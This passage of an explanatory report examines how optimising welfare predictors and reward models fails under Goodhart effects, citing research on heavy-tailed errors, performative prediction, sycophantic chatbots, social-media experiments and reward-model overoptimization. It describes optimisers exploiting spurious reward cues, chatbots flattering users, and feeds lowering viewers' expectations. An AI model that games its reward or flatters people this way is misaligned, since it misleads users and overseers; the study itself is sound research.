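For a welfare predictor, a heavy tail would mean that most predictions are slightly off and a few are absurd. Take the normal example again, but suppose that the model overrates one clip in a thousand, at random, by anything from 20 to 100 points. If the feed picks the best of 10 clips, the chosen clip is worth 1.1 on average. With 100 candidates the figure is 1.6, with 1,000 it is about 0.8, and with 10,000 it is close to zero, because by then the pool almost certainly contains several of the absurd predictions. (An error with an upper limit is not strictly heavy-tailed, but over this range it acts like one.)

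Capping the score does not limit how far the model can overrate a clip. If the model can only predict moods from 0 to 10, a wild prediction can't cause a 100-point overestimate, but actual harm has no such cap. A clip that the model rates 7 might push someone into a crisis, and the error is then as large as the harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the general point that when the measure has no long tail, the tail of its overestimates is essentially the bad tail of the goal.

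They also suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its users produces heavy tails, and they illustrate this with a simulated recommender. Each item is a number, and the user's underlying taste is 0.2. At any moment, the user wants a weighted average of that taste and all the items shown so far. After each item the user says only "higher" or "lower", and the recommender moves in that direction by steps that shrink over time. The designers choose the initial step size by testing candidates on a model of the user. That model has the right underlying taste but gives it ten times too much weight, so it underestimates how much past items will shift what the user wants.

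Across 100,000 candidate step sizes, measured and true satisfaction over 100 rounds had a correlation of 0.8. But the candidate with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of 986, less than 2% of the highest true satisfaction, 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat this as strong evidence about real systems, and the set-up probably exaggerates the effect. An exact match earns 100,000 points in a round and a miss by 0.1 earns about 100, so the totals depend almost entirely on a few near-exact matches. Real viewers' satisfaction is unlikely to fall so sharply after a small miss.

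Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can know the tail of the error in advance, and the error can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves unconstrained. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for sufficiently capable agents, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also proves that even a little information can be enough to improve on the present if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

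The first argument shows that a company cannot know beforehand where its welfare model will break, but it is less convincing about the danger this poses. The company can examine the clips its feed selects and check how the people who watched them are doing. If those people are no better off than before, the model has probably reached its limit.

### Errors that depend on welfare

The results about tails mostly assume that the error has nothing to do with G. Another commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* found this implausible, because people usually worry about proxies that work in ordinary situations and mislead in others. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and distinguish four outcomes as selection gets harder:

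- **No Goodhart effect:** the score stays informative and G approaches its maximum.
- **Benign:** the correlation between the score and G fades among the top options, but G still approaches its maximum.
- **Weak:** G stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** G sinks to its minimum.

"Strong" is a stricter term here than in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper, whose power-law example ends at the average and would count as weak.

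If G and the error are both normal and G varies more than the error, the outcome is benign however the two are correlated. For a high bar m, the average G of the selected options is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of G, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. If the error varies more than G, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so higher scores mean lower welfare even though neither variable has a heavy tail. A company could catch a model this bad in an ordinary test, because its scores would be negatively correlated with welfare from the start.

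Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case is harder to detect. G follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of zero, and large errors fall mainly on options with low G. In one version, doubling the selection threshold cuts the average G of the selected options to a quarter. If the error has a thinner power-law tail, doubling the threshold can cut average G to an eighth. A thinner tail therefore makes the result worse here, so tail thickness alone does not determine the outcome when the error depends on G.

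Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which selection fails even though the errors are normal. Suppose a model predicts welfare perfectly for very good and very bad clips but makes large, unbiased errors on ordinary ones. Let G have a standard deviation of 1, and let the error have a standard deviation of 2 for clips with G between −1 and 1 and be zero for all others. A score above 6 is then about a million times more likely to come from an ordinary clip with a large positive error than from a clip that is really worth more than 6. As the bar rises, the average G of the selected clips levels off at about 1. It would have kept rising if the model had made equally large errors on every clip, so making the model more accurate on the best clips made the selection worse.

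In the worst case, harder selection drives G towards minus infinity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show this by constructing an error that averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, but has its thickest tail where G is lowest. Measuring the average error rate, even separately for clips of different quality, would not detect the problem.

It is easy to imagine a welfare model whose errors depend on quality in this way. Clips that numb a bad mood may earn high ratings at the time and leave people worse off the next day, so the model would overestimate harmful clips the most. Research on chatbots also provides some indirect evidence. Kwa and colleagues found that sampled scores from two open reward models were consistent with light tails, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed too. Reward models have still failed under strong optimisation, so Kwa and colleagues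 suspect that the errors depend on quality.

### A cue that the model overrates

The following extension of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's feed example is not in their paper. It illustrates how much error a welfare model can have before it does more harm than good. The feed again starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), worth 16, and the designers can measure only revenue and engagement quality. The welfare model adds diversity and well-being at their correct weights, but it also rewards a fifth quantity, E, with weight β. E is a worthless cue, such as content that makes people report feeling good without doing anything else for them. It uses the same attention and screen space as the other four, so the squares of the five quantities can add up to at most 100.

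The feed now maximises the sum of the four attributes plus βE. Each of the four ends at 10/√(4 + β²), and E ends at β times that amount. True utility is the sum of the four attributes without E, so it ends at 40/√(4 + β²). Without the welfare model, true utility would end at 14.1.

| Weight on the cue, β | Share of the budget spent on the cue | True utility | Change from 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20 | +4 |
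| 1 | 20% | 17.9 | +1.9 |
| 1.5 | 36% | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 14.1 | −1.9 |
| 3 | 69% | 11.1 | −4.9 |

The welfare model beats the two-attribute proxy only if the cue is weak enough that β is below 2, and it beats the starting state only if β is below 1.5. Between those values, the company does better with the model than without it, but its users would have been better off if nobody had optimised the feed. In every row except the first, the failure has moved from neglecting diversity and well-being to wasting resources on the cue.

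A strong cue can also do more damage than any omission. With lower bounds at zero, an incomplete proxy could not push true utility below 10, because it still rewarded something of value. The cue has no value, so true utility falls below 10 once β passes 3.5 and approaches zero as β grows. The margin is also narrower for a less complete model. One that predicts well-being but not diversity beats the two-attribute proxy only if β is below about 1.2, and the starting state only if β is below about 0.7.

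Ordinary accuracy figures are a poor guide to β. Suppose that in a random sample of clips, diversity and well-being each have a standard deviation of 1, while the cue is rare and has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the three vary independently, a model with β = 3 has a correlation of 0.98 with the true sum of diversity and well-being, but the feed that optimises the model still ends at 11.1. If the company tests the model against survey answers that also rise with the cue, it may find no error.

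*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an even smaller example. A chatbot can produce three answers, with true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It produces each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. A reward model that mixes quality with a spurious feature scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Over the chatbot's normal output, reward and quality have a correlation of nearly 0.9, because the third answer is rare. A chatbot that maximises the reward gives only the third answer, the worst of the three. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimisation tends to find such rare outputs.

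An error in the estimate can do harm even when the output it overrates doesn't get the highest score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near a bad output that scores above the system's current average but below the best output. In a feed, a mildly overrated type of clip could hold up improvement for a long time even though a better type scores higher.

### Symptoms mistaken for causes

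A company usually starts building a welfare model from passive records of what people watched and how they said they felt. These records show correlations but not causes, so a worthless cue can enter the model through causal Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the equivalent problem for chatbots. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better.

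In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) consider a company that scores job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source software. Applicants who learn this will contribute more. The score encourages improvement if contributing builds skill, but if skilled people merely happen to contribute more, it encourages gaming, which raises the score and leaves skill unchanged. The same records fit both explanations. Miller and colleagues prove that designing scoring rules that reliably encourage improvement is at least as hard as causal inference, because anyone who can do it can also work out which variables cause which.

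Here, the feed takes the applicant's place. Suppose the model has learned that people who are doing well send cheerful messages in the evening. The feed can then raise its score by prompting people to send such messages, which may not make them any better off.

It might still help if changing a symptom and its cause together is easier than changing the symptom alone. Miller and colleagues give an example of this in which a score depends only on the symptom. Similarly, a model that rewards cheerful messages will improve people's lives if the easiest way to get more of those messages is to help people arrange to see their friends, but not if it is easier to add a button that sends a ready-made one. So the company needs to know which changes the feed can easily make, as well as what causes what.

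In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models on tens of thousands of comparisons between simulated robot movements. On three tasks, the models picked the better movement in 93% to 98% of unseen pairs, but robots that optimised the learned rewards succeeded only 10%, 60% and 1% of the time, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for robots that optimised the true reward. In one task, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward moving it further in that direction, and the robot moved it past the mouth towards the back of the patient's head.

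A related confusion arises when a model learns from people's choices. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that people often choose something unpleasant because of what it leads to. For example, someone might dislike browsing dating profiles (−1 point an evening) but do it to get a good date (20 points). After each date, 50 ordinary evenings pass before they browse again. Over the full cycle, they average about 0.4 points an evening.

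Suppose a model estimated from how often people choose to browse assigns an evening of browsing a value of +1. An app that optimises this model can score 1 point an evening by keeping the person browsing forever, but only about 0.4 by letting them go on dates. A person who only browses averages −1, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that in an example with this structure, even a slight confusion of means with ends leads to the worst result if the final reward is large enough and rare enough. They also prove that a standard way of learning rewards from choices produces this confusion when people judge each step by where it leads.

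The theorem covers only that constructed example, though they expect the problem to be wider. A model trained on how people feel while browsing would probably avoid it, as would the potential-based shaping that Anderson and colleagues propose for chatbots, in which the extra rewards cancel out over a conversation.

### Producers and viewers who respond

So far the cue has been a fixed flaw that the feed finds. Producers who learn that the model rewards the cue will also add it to their clips, which is gaming in Miller and colleagues' sense.

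Producers can do damage even if the model's weight on the cue never changes. Suppose β is 1, so the feed would end at 17.9. If producers learn to pack twice as much of the cue into the same screen time, each unit of attention earns twice the false reward. The feed then behaves as if β were 2 and ends at 14.1, which cancels the whole benefit of the welfare model. A test the company ran before producers adapted would not have predicted this.

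The optimiser can also change the viewers whose reports train the model, as in the earlier example of a feed that lowers people's expectations. This can happen without anyone programming it, because a company that tries thousands of ranking policies and keeps those with the best ratings three months later will keep some that improved people's evenings and some that led people to expect less.

A feed's average rating can also rise because dissatisfied viewers leave. If half of the viewers rate it 8 and half rate it 4, the average is 6. If the second group leaves, the average rises to 8, even though no one's life has improved.

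*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its experiments were unlikely to capture active manipulation by the optimiser because the models were too weak for it, and warns that the results might not hold for stronger models. But the feed in these examples does not need that ability. It needs only a search over many policies and a rating that its behaviour can influence.

### When retraining corrects the error

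The usual reply is that a company can refit a flawed model. Once the feed starts to push a worthless cue, many more viewers see it, and the next survey should show that the cue does nothing for them. If each refit halves a cue weight that starts at 3, true utility in the feed example rises from 11.1 to 16 and then to 18.7.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell partly support this reply. In their model, a person who revises the proxy at regular intervals can gain from the robot's work even if the robot acts in the worst way the proxy allows. But the person bases each revision on the current state of the world, including the attributes that the proxy omits. A company that could see those attributes would need a welfare model much less.

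In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study retraining when a model's predictions influence the outcomes it predicts, including when people game the model. They prove that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, one that further retraining would leave unchanged. The training loss, which measures prediction error, must be smooth and curve upwards everywhere, and a small change in the model must cause only a small change in the data. The exact limit, given in the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), is that the data's sensitivity to the model must be less than the loss's minimum curvature divided by its smoothness constant.

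Without these conditions, retraining may never settle, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a case where no stable model exists. The condition on the data would fail for a feed if a slight change in the model made thousands of producers switch formats. Each new model would then be applied to clips unlike those it was trained on.

A stable model can also perform poorly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model has the largest prediction error of any model, when each is measured on the data it brings about. Retraining reliably leads to that model for a range of sensitivities within the permitted limit.

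Hardt (2026) is more optimistic in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. He assumes that the outcome has a part that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, plus a part that the prediction itself causes, as when a platform increases a video's watch time by displaying it more prominently because its predicted watch time is high. Suppose the outcome equals quality plus half the prediction. If the first prediction is zero for every video, repeated retraining gives predictions of 1, 1.5 and 1.75 times the quality, approaching 2 times. These predictions overstate quality but rank the videos correctly. If each unit of prediction adds more than one unit to the outcome, the predictions grow without limit, but a sufficient penalty on large predictions makes them settle in proportion to quality again.

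This holds only if the feedback is equally strong for every video. Suppose one video has a quality of 1 and gains extra watch time equal to 80% of its prediction, while another has a quality of 3 and gains none. Without a penalty, retraining settles on predictions of 5 and 3, so the worse video ranks first. Hardt's result also requires every kind of video to keep appearing. If the feed stops showing one kind because its predictions are too low, no new data will correct them.

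Missing answers cause a similar problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on the outcomes a company observes can distort the process and remove the guarantee that it settles. Its proposed objective keeps the model within a bounded distance of the true stable point. A feed whose unhappiest users leave or stop answering surveys would need a similar correction.

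Retraining is most likely to correct confusions of cause and symptom, because a new version of the feed is a kind of experiment. If the company recommends wedding videos to a random group of unhappy people and their mood does not change, it has evidence that the videos do not make people happier, which years of passive records could not provide. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) reviews methods that use successive or published scoring rules in this way, though these methods depend on assumptions about how the variables affect one another. Tien and colleagues also stress the value of data that cover more situations and of asking for new feedback as the system learns.

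All of these methods depend on the outcome the company collects. The results on performative prediction concern errors in predicting that outcome, so a model can be stable and accurate while it predicts the satisfaction of people whose expectations the feed has lowered. The same problem arises if the worthless cue E is content that makes people report feeling good. Its effect on the reports is real and may not depend on the model, which would make it part of Hardt's stable signal. Each new survey would then confirm the cue's weight, and the company could discover the error only by measuring welfare in a way the cue does not affect.

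## How well surveys and outcome studies measure welfare

To catch errors like these, a company needs a measure of welfare to check its model against. It needs one even earlier, for training, because the model learns from labels. A label is the value the model should predict for an example, such as a viewer's rating of a clip. If the labels leave out lost sleep, a model that reproduces them perfectly will leave it out too.

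### Why behaviour is not enough

Platforms already record what people do, so behaviour would be the easiest label to collect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how behaviour can mislead even a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may keep eating them while hoping that someone takes the bowl away.

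Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive. With probability p, an item appeals to it and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. System 2 is reflective, and it decides whether to open the app and, whenever system 1 has lost interest, whether to leave. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Each item is worth v on average until system 2 has had enough, and nothing after that. With each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever they would otherwise be doing. Kleinberg and colleagues count only system 2's utility as the user's welfare.

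On average the user wants 1/(1 − q) items, then stays for another p/(1 − p) because system 1 keeps going. The expected welfare from a visit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1, q is 0.9 and p is 0. The user watches ten items and gains 5. The platform then tests two new rankings, and both raise the average session to 14 items. Under the first, the content holds the user's interest for longer, so the user wants all 14 items and gains 7. Under the second, p rises to 0.8. The user still wants ten items but watches four more, and the gain drops to 1. If the platform keeps raising p, sessions get longer until p passes 5/6, when a visit is no longer worth making and the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p can change, the value that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero gain.

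In this model, longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are a warning sign, because people stop visiting when it is no longer worthwhile. A company could also suggest a break during a session and see who leaves, since those people had probably had enough already. But these interpretations depend on assumptions about why people leave, which behavioural data cannot confirm. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest asking some users how they felt about a session. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop consuming.

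Surveys draw on system 2, since people have to stop and think to answer them. The model is built on the assumption that system 2 judgments about what is good for the user are correct, which is sometimes false. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that researchers should distinguish behaviour, preference and value, and combine surveys of reflective preferences with direct measures of well-being.

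### The candidate labels

The quickest survey label is a rating of a single clip or reply. A company can also ask whether the person wants to see more content like it, which is a stated preference. Much broader measures include the 0-to-10 question about life satisfaction and multi-part scales such as the PERMA Profiler, a 23-item questionnaire built around positive emotion, engagement (absorption in an activity, not clicks), relationships, meaning and accomplishment. A company can also wait and ask about outcomes, such as whether someone regrets a decision they made after talking to a chatbot.

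| Label | What it omits | When it arrives | How it can rise without a gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of one clip or reply | Later effects, and effects on other people | Within seconds | Flattery, or content that feels good only at the time |
| Stated preference over content | Side effects that the person does not notice or does not mind | Within minutes | Content that confirms the person's loyalties |
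| Life-satisfaction question | Whatever the person underweights when answering | After weeks or months | Lower expectations, or unhappy users leaving |
| PERMA Profiler | Topics without a question, such as money and sleep | After weeks or months, from people willing to finish it | Gains in the parts that are cheapest to raise |
| Later regret | Harms that the person does not trace to the product | After days or weeks | Persuading people that they chose well |

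The slow labels cover more of life than the quick ones but, unlike them, can't be matched to a particular clip. Someone who watches 200 clips a day and answers a survey once a month provides one label for about 6,000 clips. Anderson and colleagues describe the same difficulty for chatbots, where training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful.

Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising regret, though it may look like a good compromise because people can often name the purchase or evening they regret. In the example above, suppose that content with more impulsive appeal is also somewhat more enjoyable, so that v is 1.5 + 0.4p. At p = 0, nobody watches an unwanted item and the gain is 5. At p = 0.5, people watch one unwanted item per visit on average, but the better content more than makes up for it and the gain is 6. A company that minimised regret would choose the feed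 with p = 0. It could also minimise regret by driving its users away, since people who never open the app have no time on it to regret.

### Well-being scores as targets

Governments considering well-being as a policy goal face a similar choice of labels. In *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*, the economists Benjamin, Cooper, Heffetz and Kimball want governments to collect well-being surveys but warn against relying on a single question. (They cut the passage from a published paper, and Kimball posted it on his blog.) They argue that answers to a life-satisfaction question may give the parts of life different weights from the ones people would choose themselves. The answers can track well-being while nobody is trying to raise them, but once they become a target, a government with a limited budget will in effect search for whatever raises life satisfaction most relative to everything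 else that matters.

Suppose that well-being is the sum of mood and financial security, but that people's survey answers weight mood by 1.5 and security by 0.5. If the two usually rise and fall together, the answers follow well-being closely. A shopping app that optimises the answers could find purchases that raise mood by 0.5 and cut security by 1. The answers would rise by 0.25 while well-being fell by 0.5.

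Benjamin and colleagues give similar examples for governments. If life satisfaction gives too little weight to the future, to people in other countries or to income, a well-meaning government that targets it may spend too little on education, foreign aid or income support. They write that a government can be certain the target won't backfire only if it knows that the measure cannot rise while overall well-being falls. No survey of the present population could establish this.

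Their evidence that the weights are wrong comes from hypothetical choices. People were more likely to choose a higher-income option than to expect it to make them happier or more satisfied. The economists infer that the survey questions give income too little weight. Under Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people may instead be choosing the money by mistake, and the survey answer may be right. But that model concerns impulsive choices, and these were deliberate, which favours the economists' interpretation. They also report that such gaps between choices and expected happiness or satisfaction persist where other explanations are less plausible.

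A multi-part scale would let a company see the weights and argue about them. Benjamin and colleagues consider an index built from several questions promising, though they say that theoretical and practical problems remain. The PERMA Profiler's overall score is essentially an average that weights its five parts equally. Equal weights may not match what people care about, and the economists' argument would also apply to a badly weighted index if it were optimised.

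### Chatbots that people rate highly

Developers refine chatbots using people's judgements of which replies are better, and experiments published in *Science* show what such judgements can miss. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 chatbots, including GPT-4o and other models of that generation, endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. They also tested the chatbots on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the chatbots took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

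The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in such a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set either to endorse what they had done or to disapprove of it.

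After the live chats, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" (about 1.0 point on a seven-point scale) and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (about 0.5 points). The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where that willingness fell by 21% and 28%. Participants nevertheless rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, so a company that trained on these ratings would choose the agreeable chatbot. In two of the experiments, including the live one, participants were also 13% more likely to say they would return to it.

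Cheng and colleagues measured judgements and intentions, not well-being. In the live chats they heard only one side of each conflict, so some participants may well have been right. They did not include a neutral chatbot because people in pilot work tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore compare approval with disapproval, and part of the difference could come from the disapproving chatbot making people unusually contrite. These limitations do not affect the main point about labels, which is that the ratings did not capture a change in how people meant to treat somebody else, and that other person does not rate the reply.

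Asking about outcomes a few weeks later does not necessarily solve the problem. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people chosen to represent the UK population. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% of the participants returned two to three weeks later, and 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice.

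The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and well-being into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower, relative to their starting point, than those who had discussed a hobby. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so the advice had produced no detectable advantage. About 6% to 8% of participants had noticeably worse scores on short depression or anxiety scales than at the start, at similar rates in every group.

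Luettgau and colleagues later asked people who had received personal advice from a chatbot whether it had made them feel better. Those who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not, and their overall well-being had also improved more. The same differences appeared in the control group, which had talked about hobbies. Perhaps acting on any suggestion does people good, or perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better. A company that collected these answers as a training label without a control group would conclude that following its chatbot's advice improves people's lives, and could not see that advice on personal problems had no special benefit.

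The trial does not show that the advice was useless, because the control group also talked to a chatbot and often came away with suggestions, and there was no group without a conversation. It also tested only a single conversation in a general population, with a filter that removed harmful replies. Participants reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, which may exaggerate how often they did. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with real donations. Participants judged chatbot advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their donations did not differ whether they had talked to a chatbot, a person or nobody.

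### What people say they want in a feed

For feeds, the most direct comparison between behaviour and stated preference comes from Twitter. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users in February 2023: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users then saw the two sets mixed together and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

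Users liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they rated the engagement-ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranking also favoured tweets that expressed anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24), and it left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological feed. So for politics, at least, the ranking that increased time spent also selected tweets that users said they liked less.

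In an exploratory analysis, the researchers took the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated and kept the ten that the user most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-based one. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, and users' feelings about the other side did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

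Stated preference is thus an improvement, but it misses hostility aimed at other people, which readers do not seem to mind. Many tweets had the same preference score, so Milli and colleagues tried putting the less hostile ones first instead of breaking ties at random. This greatly reduced hostility to opponents without giving readers more content from their own side, which suggests that adding a second variable can sometimes correct for what the first one misses. But the test only re-ranked 20 tweets, about half of which came from the engagement-based ranking. Nobody used the new feeds, and writers had no chance to adapt to them.

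### Paying people to leave Facebook

Two experiments by overlapping teams show that broad measures of well-being can detect the effects of a whole platform. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users in 2018 and asked how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Among the 61% who would accept less than $102, the researchers paid a random group $102 to deactivate, while a control group stayed on Facebook.

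Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day and raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Life satisfaction rose by 0.12 and happiness by 0.08. When the researchers texted people every day to ask how they felt, the answers moved by only 0.01 to 0.06 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance, so the result depends somewhat on whether people describe the past month or the present moment. People who left also knew less about the news (by 0.19 standard deviations) and held less polarised political views (by 0.16), changes that a well-being index would not measure.

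Facebook is very valuable to its users when measured by the money they would accept to give it up, but by the well-being index they are slightly better off without it. The median user wanted $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. The average was $180, or about $31 billion across 172 million US users. People who had just spent four weeks away lowered their price for another four by at most 14%, although about 80% of those who left said that leaving had been good for them. Allcott and colleagues do not settle which measure should count, because well-being questions may leave out things that people want and money valuations are easy to manipulate. A welfare model would learn to offer people more Facebook if trained on money valuations and less if trained on the well-being index.

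*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the second experiment, which covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. The researchers paid one group to stay off the platform for six weeks and a control group to stay off for one week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, but the Instagram result was not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested. App records showed that people spent most of the time saved from Facebook and all of the time saved from Instagram in other apps.

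Both experiments can also be used to check estimates based on passive records. In the 2018 data, heavier users were unhappier, and the correlation alone would have implied an effect of 0.23 standard deviations, more than twice the experimental estimate. A company could not correct for this by scaling its estimates down, because in the 2020 data the usual non-experimental methods erred in unpredictable directions. This is a practical reason to train welfare models on randomised changes to the feed.

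Such experiments need very large samples when effects are this small. A study needs about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a ranking change with a tenth of the effect of leaving Facebook would need about 440,000 people in each group, all answering the survey. A large platform could do this for a few important decisions but not for each clip, so a model of clip-level welfare has to rely on the quick labels or on guesses about how a month's well-being divides among thousands of clips.

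### From two options to thousands

Randomised studies like these are good at finding average effects and exposing gaps between measures. If ratings rise while people's willingness to apologise falls, a company has found a neglected welfare variable and can start to measure it. But the studies do not test whether a label stays accurate under optimisation pressure. Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of chatbot, and the Facebook experiments compared having an account with not having one. In each case the researchers chose the options, and no system had searched for whatever would score best on the welfare measure.

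Milli and colleagues' preference-based feed comes closest, but it applied only light selection pressure. Keeping the best ten of 20 tweets is roughly like keeping the top half of a normal distribution, whose members average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 10,000 candidates would be about 3.9 standard deviations above it. A label that works well under light selection may fail under heavy selection, where flattery, loyalty and lowered expectations can raise the score far more. Only a test that increases the pressure and measures welfare separately would show whether it does.

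## Experiments that optimise against a learned model of what people want

Researchers have run tests of this kind on chatbots but have seldom measured welfare. The main obstacle is cost. To track true utility as optimisation pressure rises, someone has to judge new outputs at every stage, and small differences show up only across many judgements.

### A model in place of people

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by replacing the people with a large reward model, the "gold" scorer, whose scores they treated as true utility. The gold scorer compared 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, the proxies. They then optimised a chatbot against a proxy alone and checked the gold score of its replies at each stage. In the notation used for the video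 feed, the gold score is W and the proxy's score is Ŵ.

They optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n replies and the one with the highest proxy score is used. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the chatbot so that replies with high proxy scores become more likely. They measured how far each method had moved the chatbot using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero if the optimised chatbot gives every reply with the same probability as the original, and it grows as the chatbot more often gives replies that were rare in the original. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 replies gives about 5.9 and choosing from 60,000 about 10.

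Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in gold score over the original chatbot. The fitted curves are:

- **Best-of-n sampling:** R = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 replies, and it still fitted when they extended the search to 60,000. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for a similar gain, so distances are comparable only within one method.

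Normally distributed noise alone cannot make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. The features that chatbots exploit can be mundane. For example, a case study in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies.

### Whether a better model removes the peak

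Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the size of the reward model, so the effect can be illustrated by changing β alone. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.4. Cutting β to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises the gain to 1.8. But the curve eventually turns down for any β above zero, so on this evidence a better model delays the decline without preventing it. The formula might not hold for much better proxies, since the largest one tested had only half as many parameters as the gold scorer.

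More labelled comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons made a substantial difference, while training four times on the same ones had no effect.

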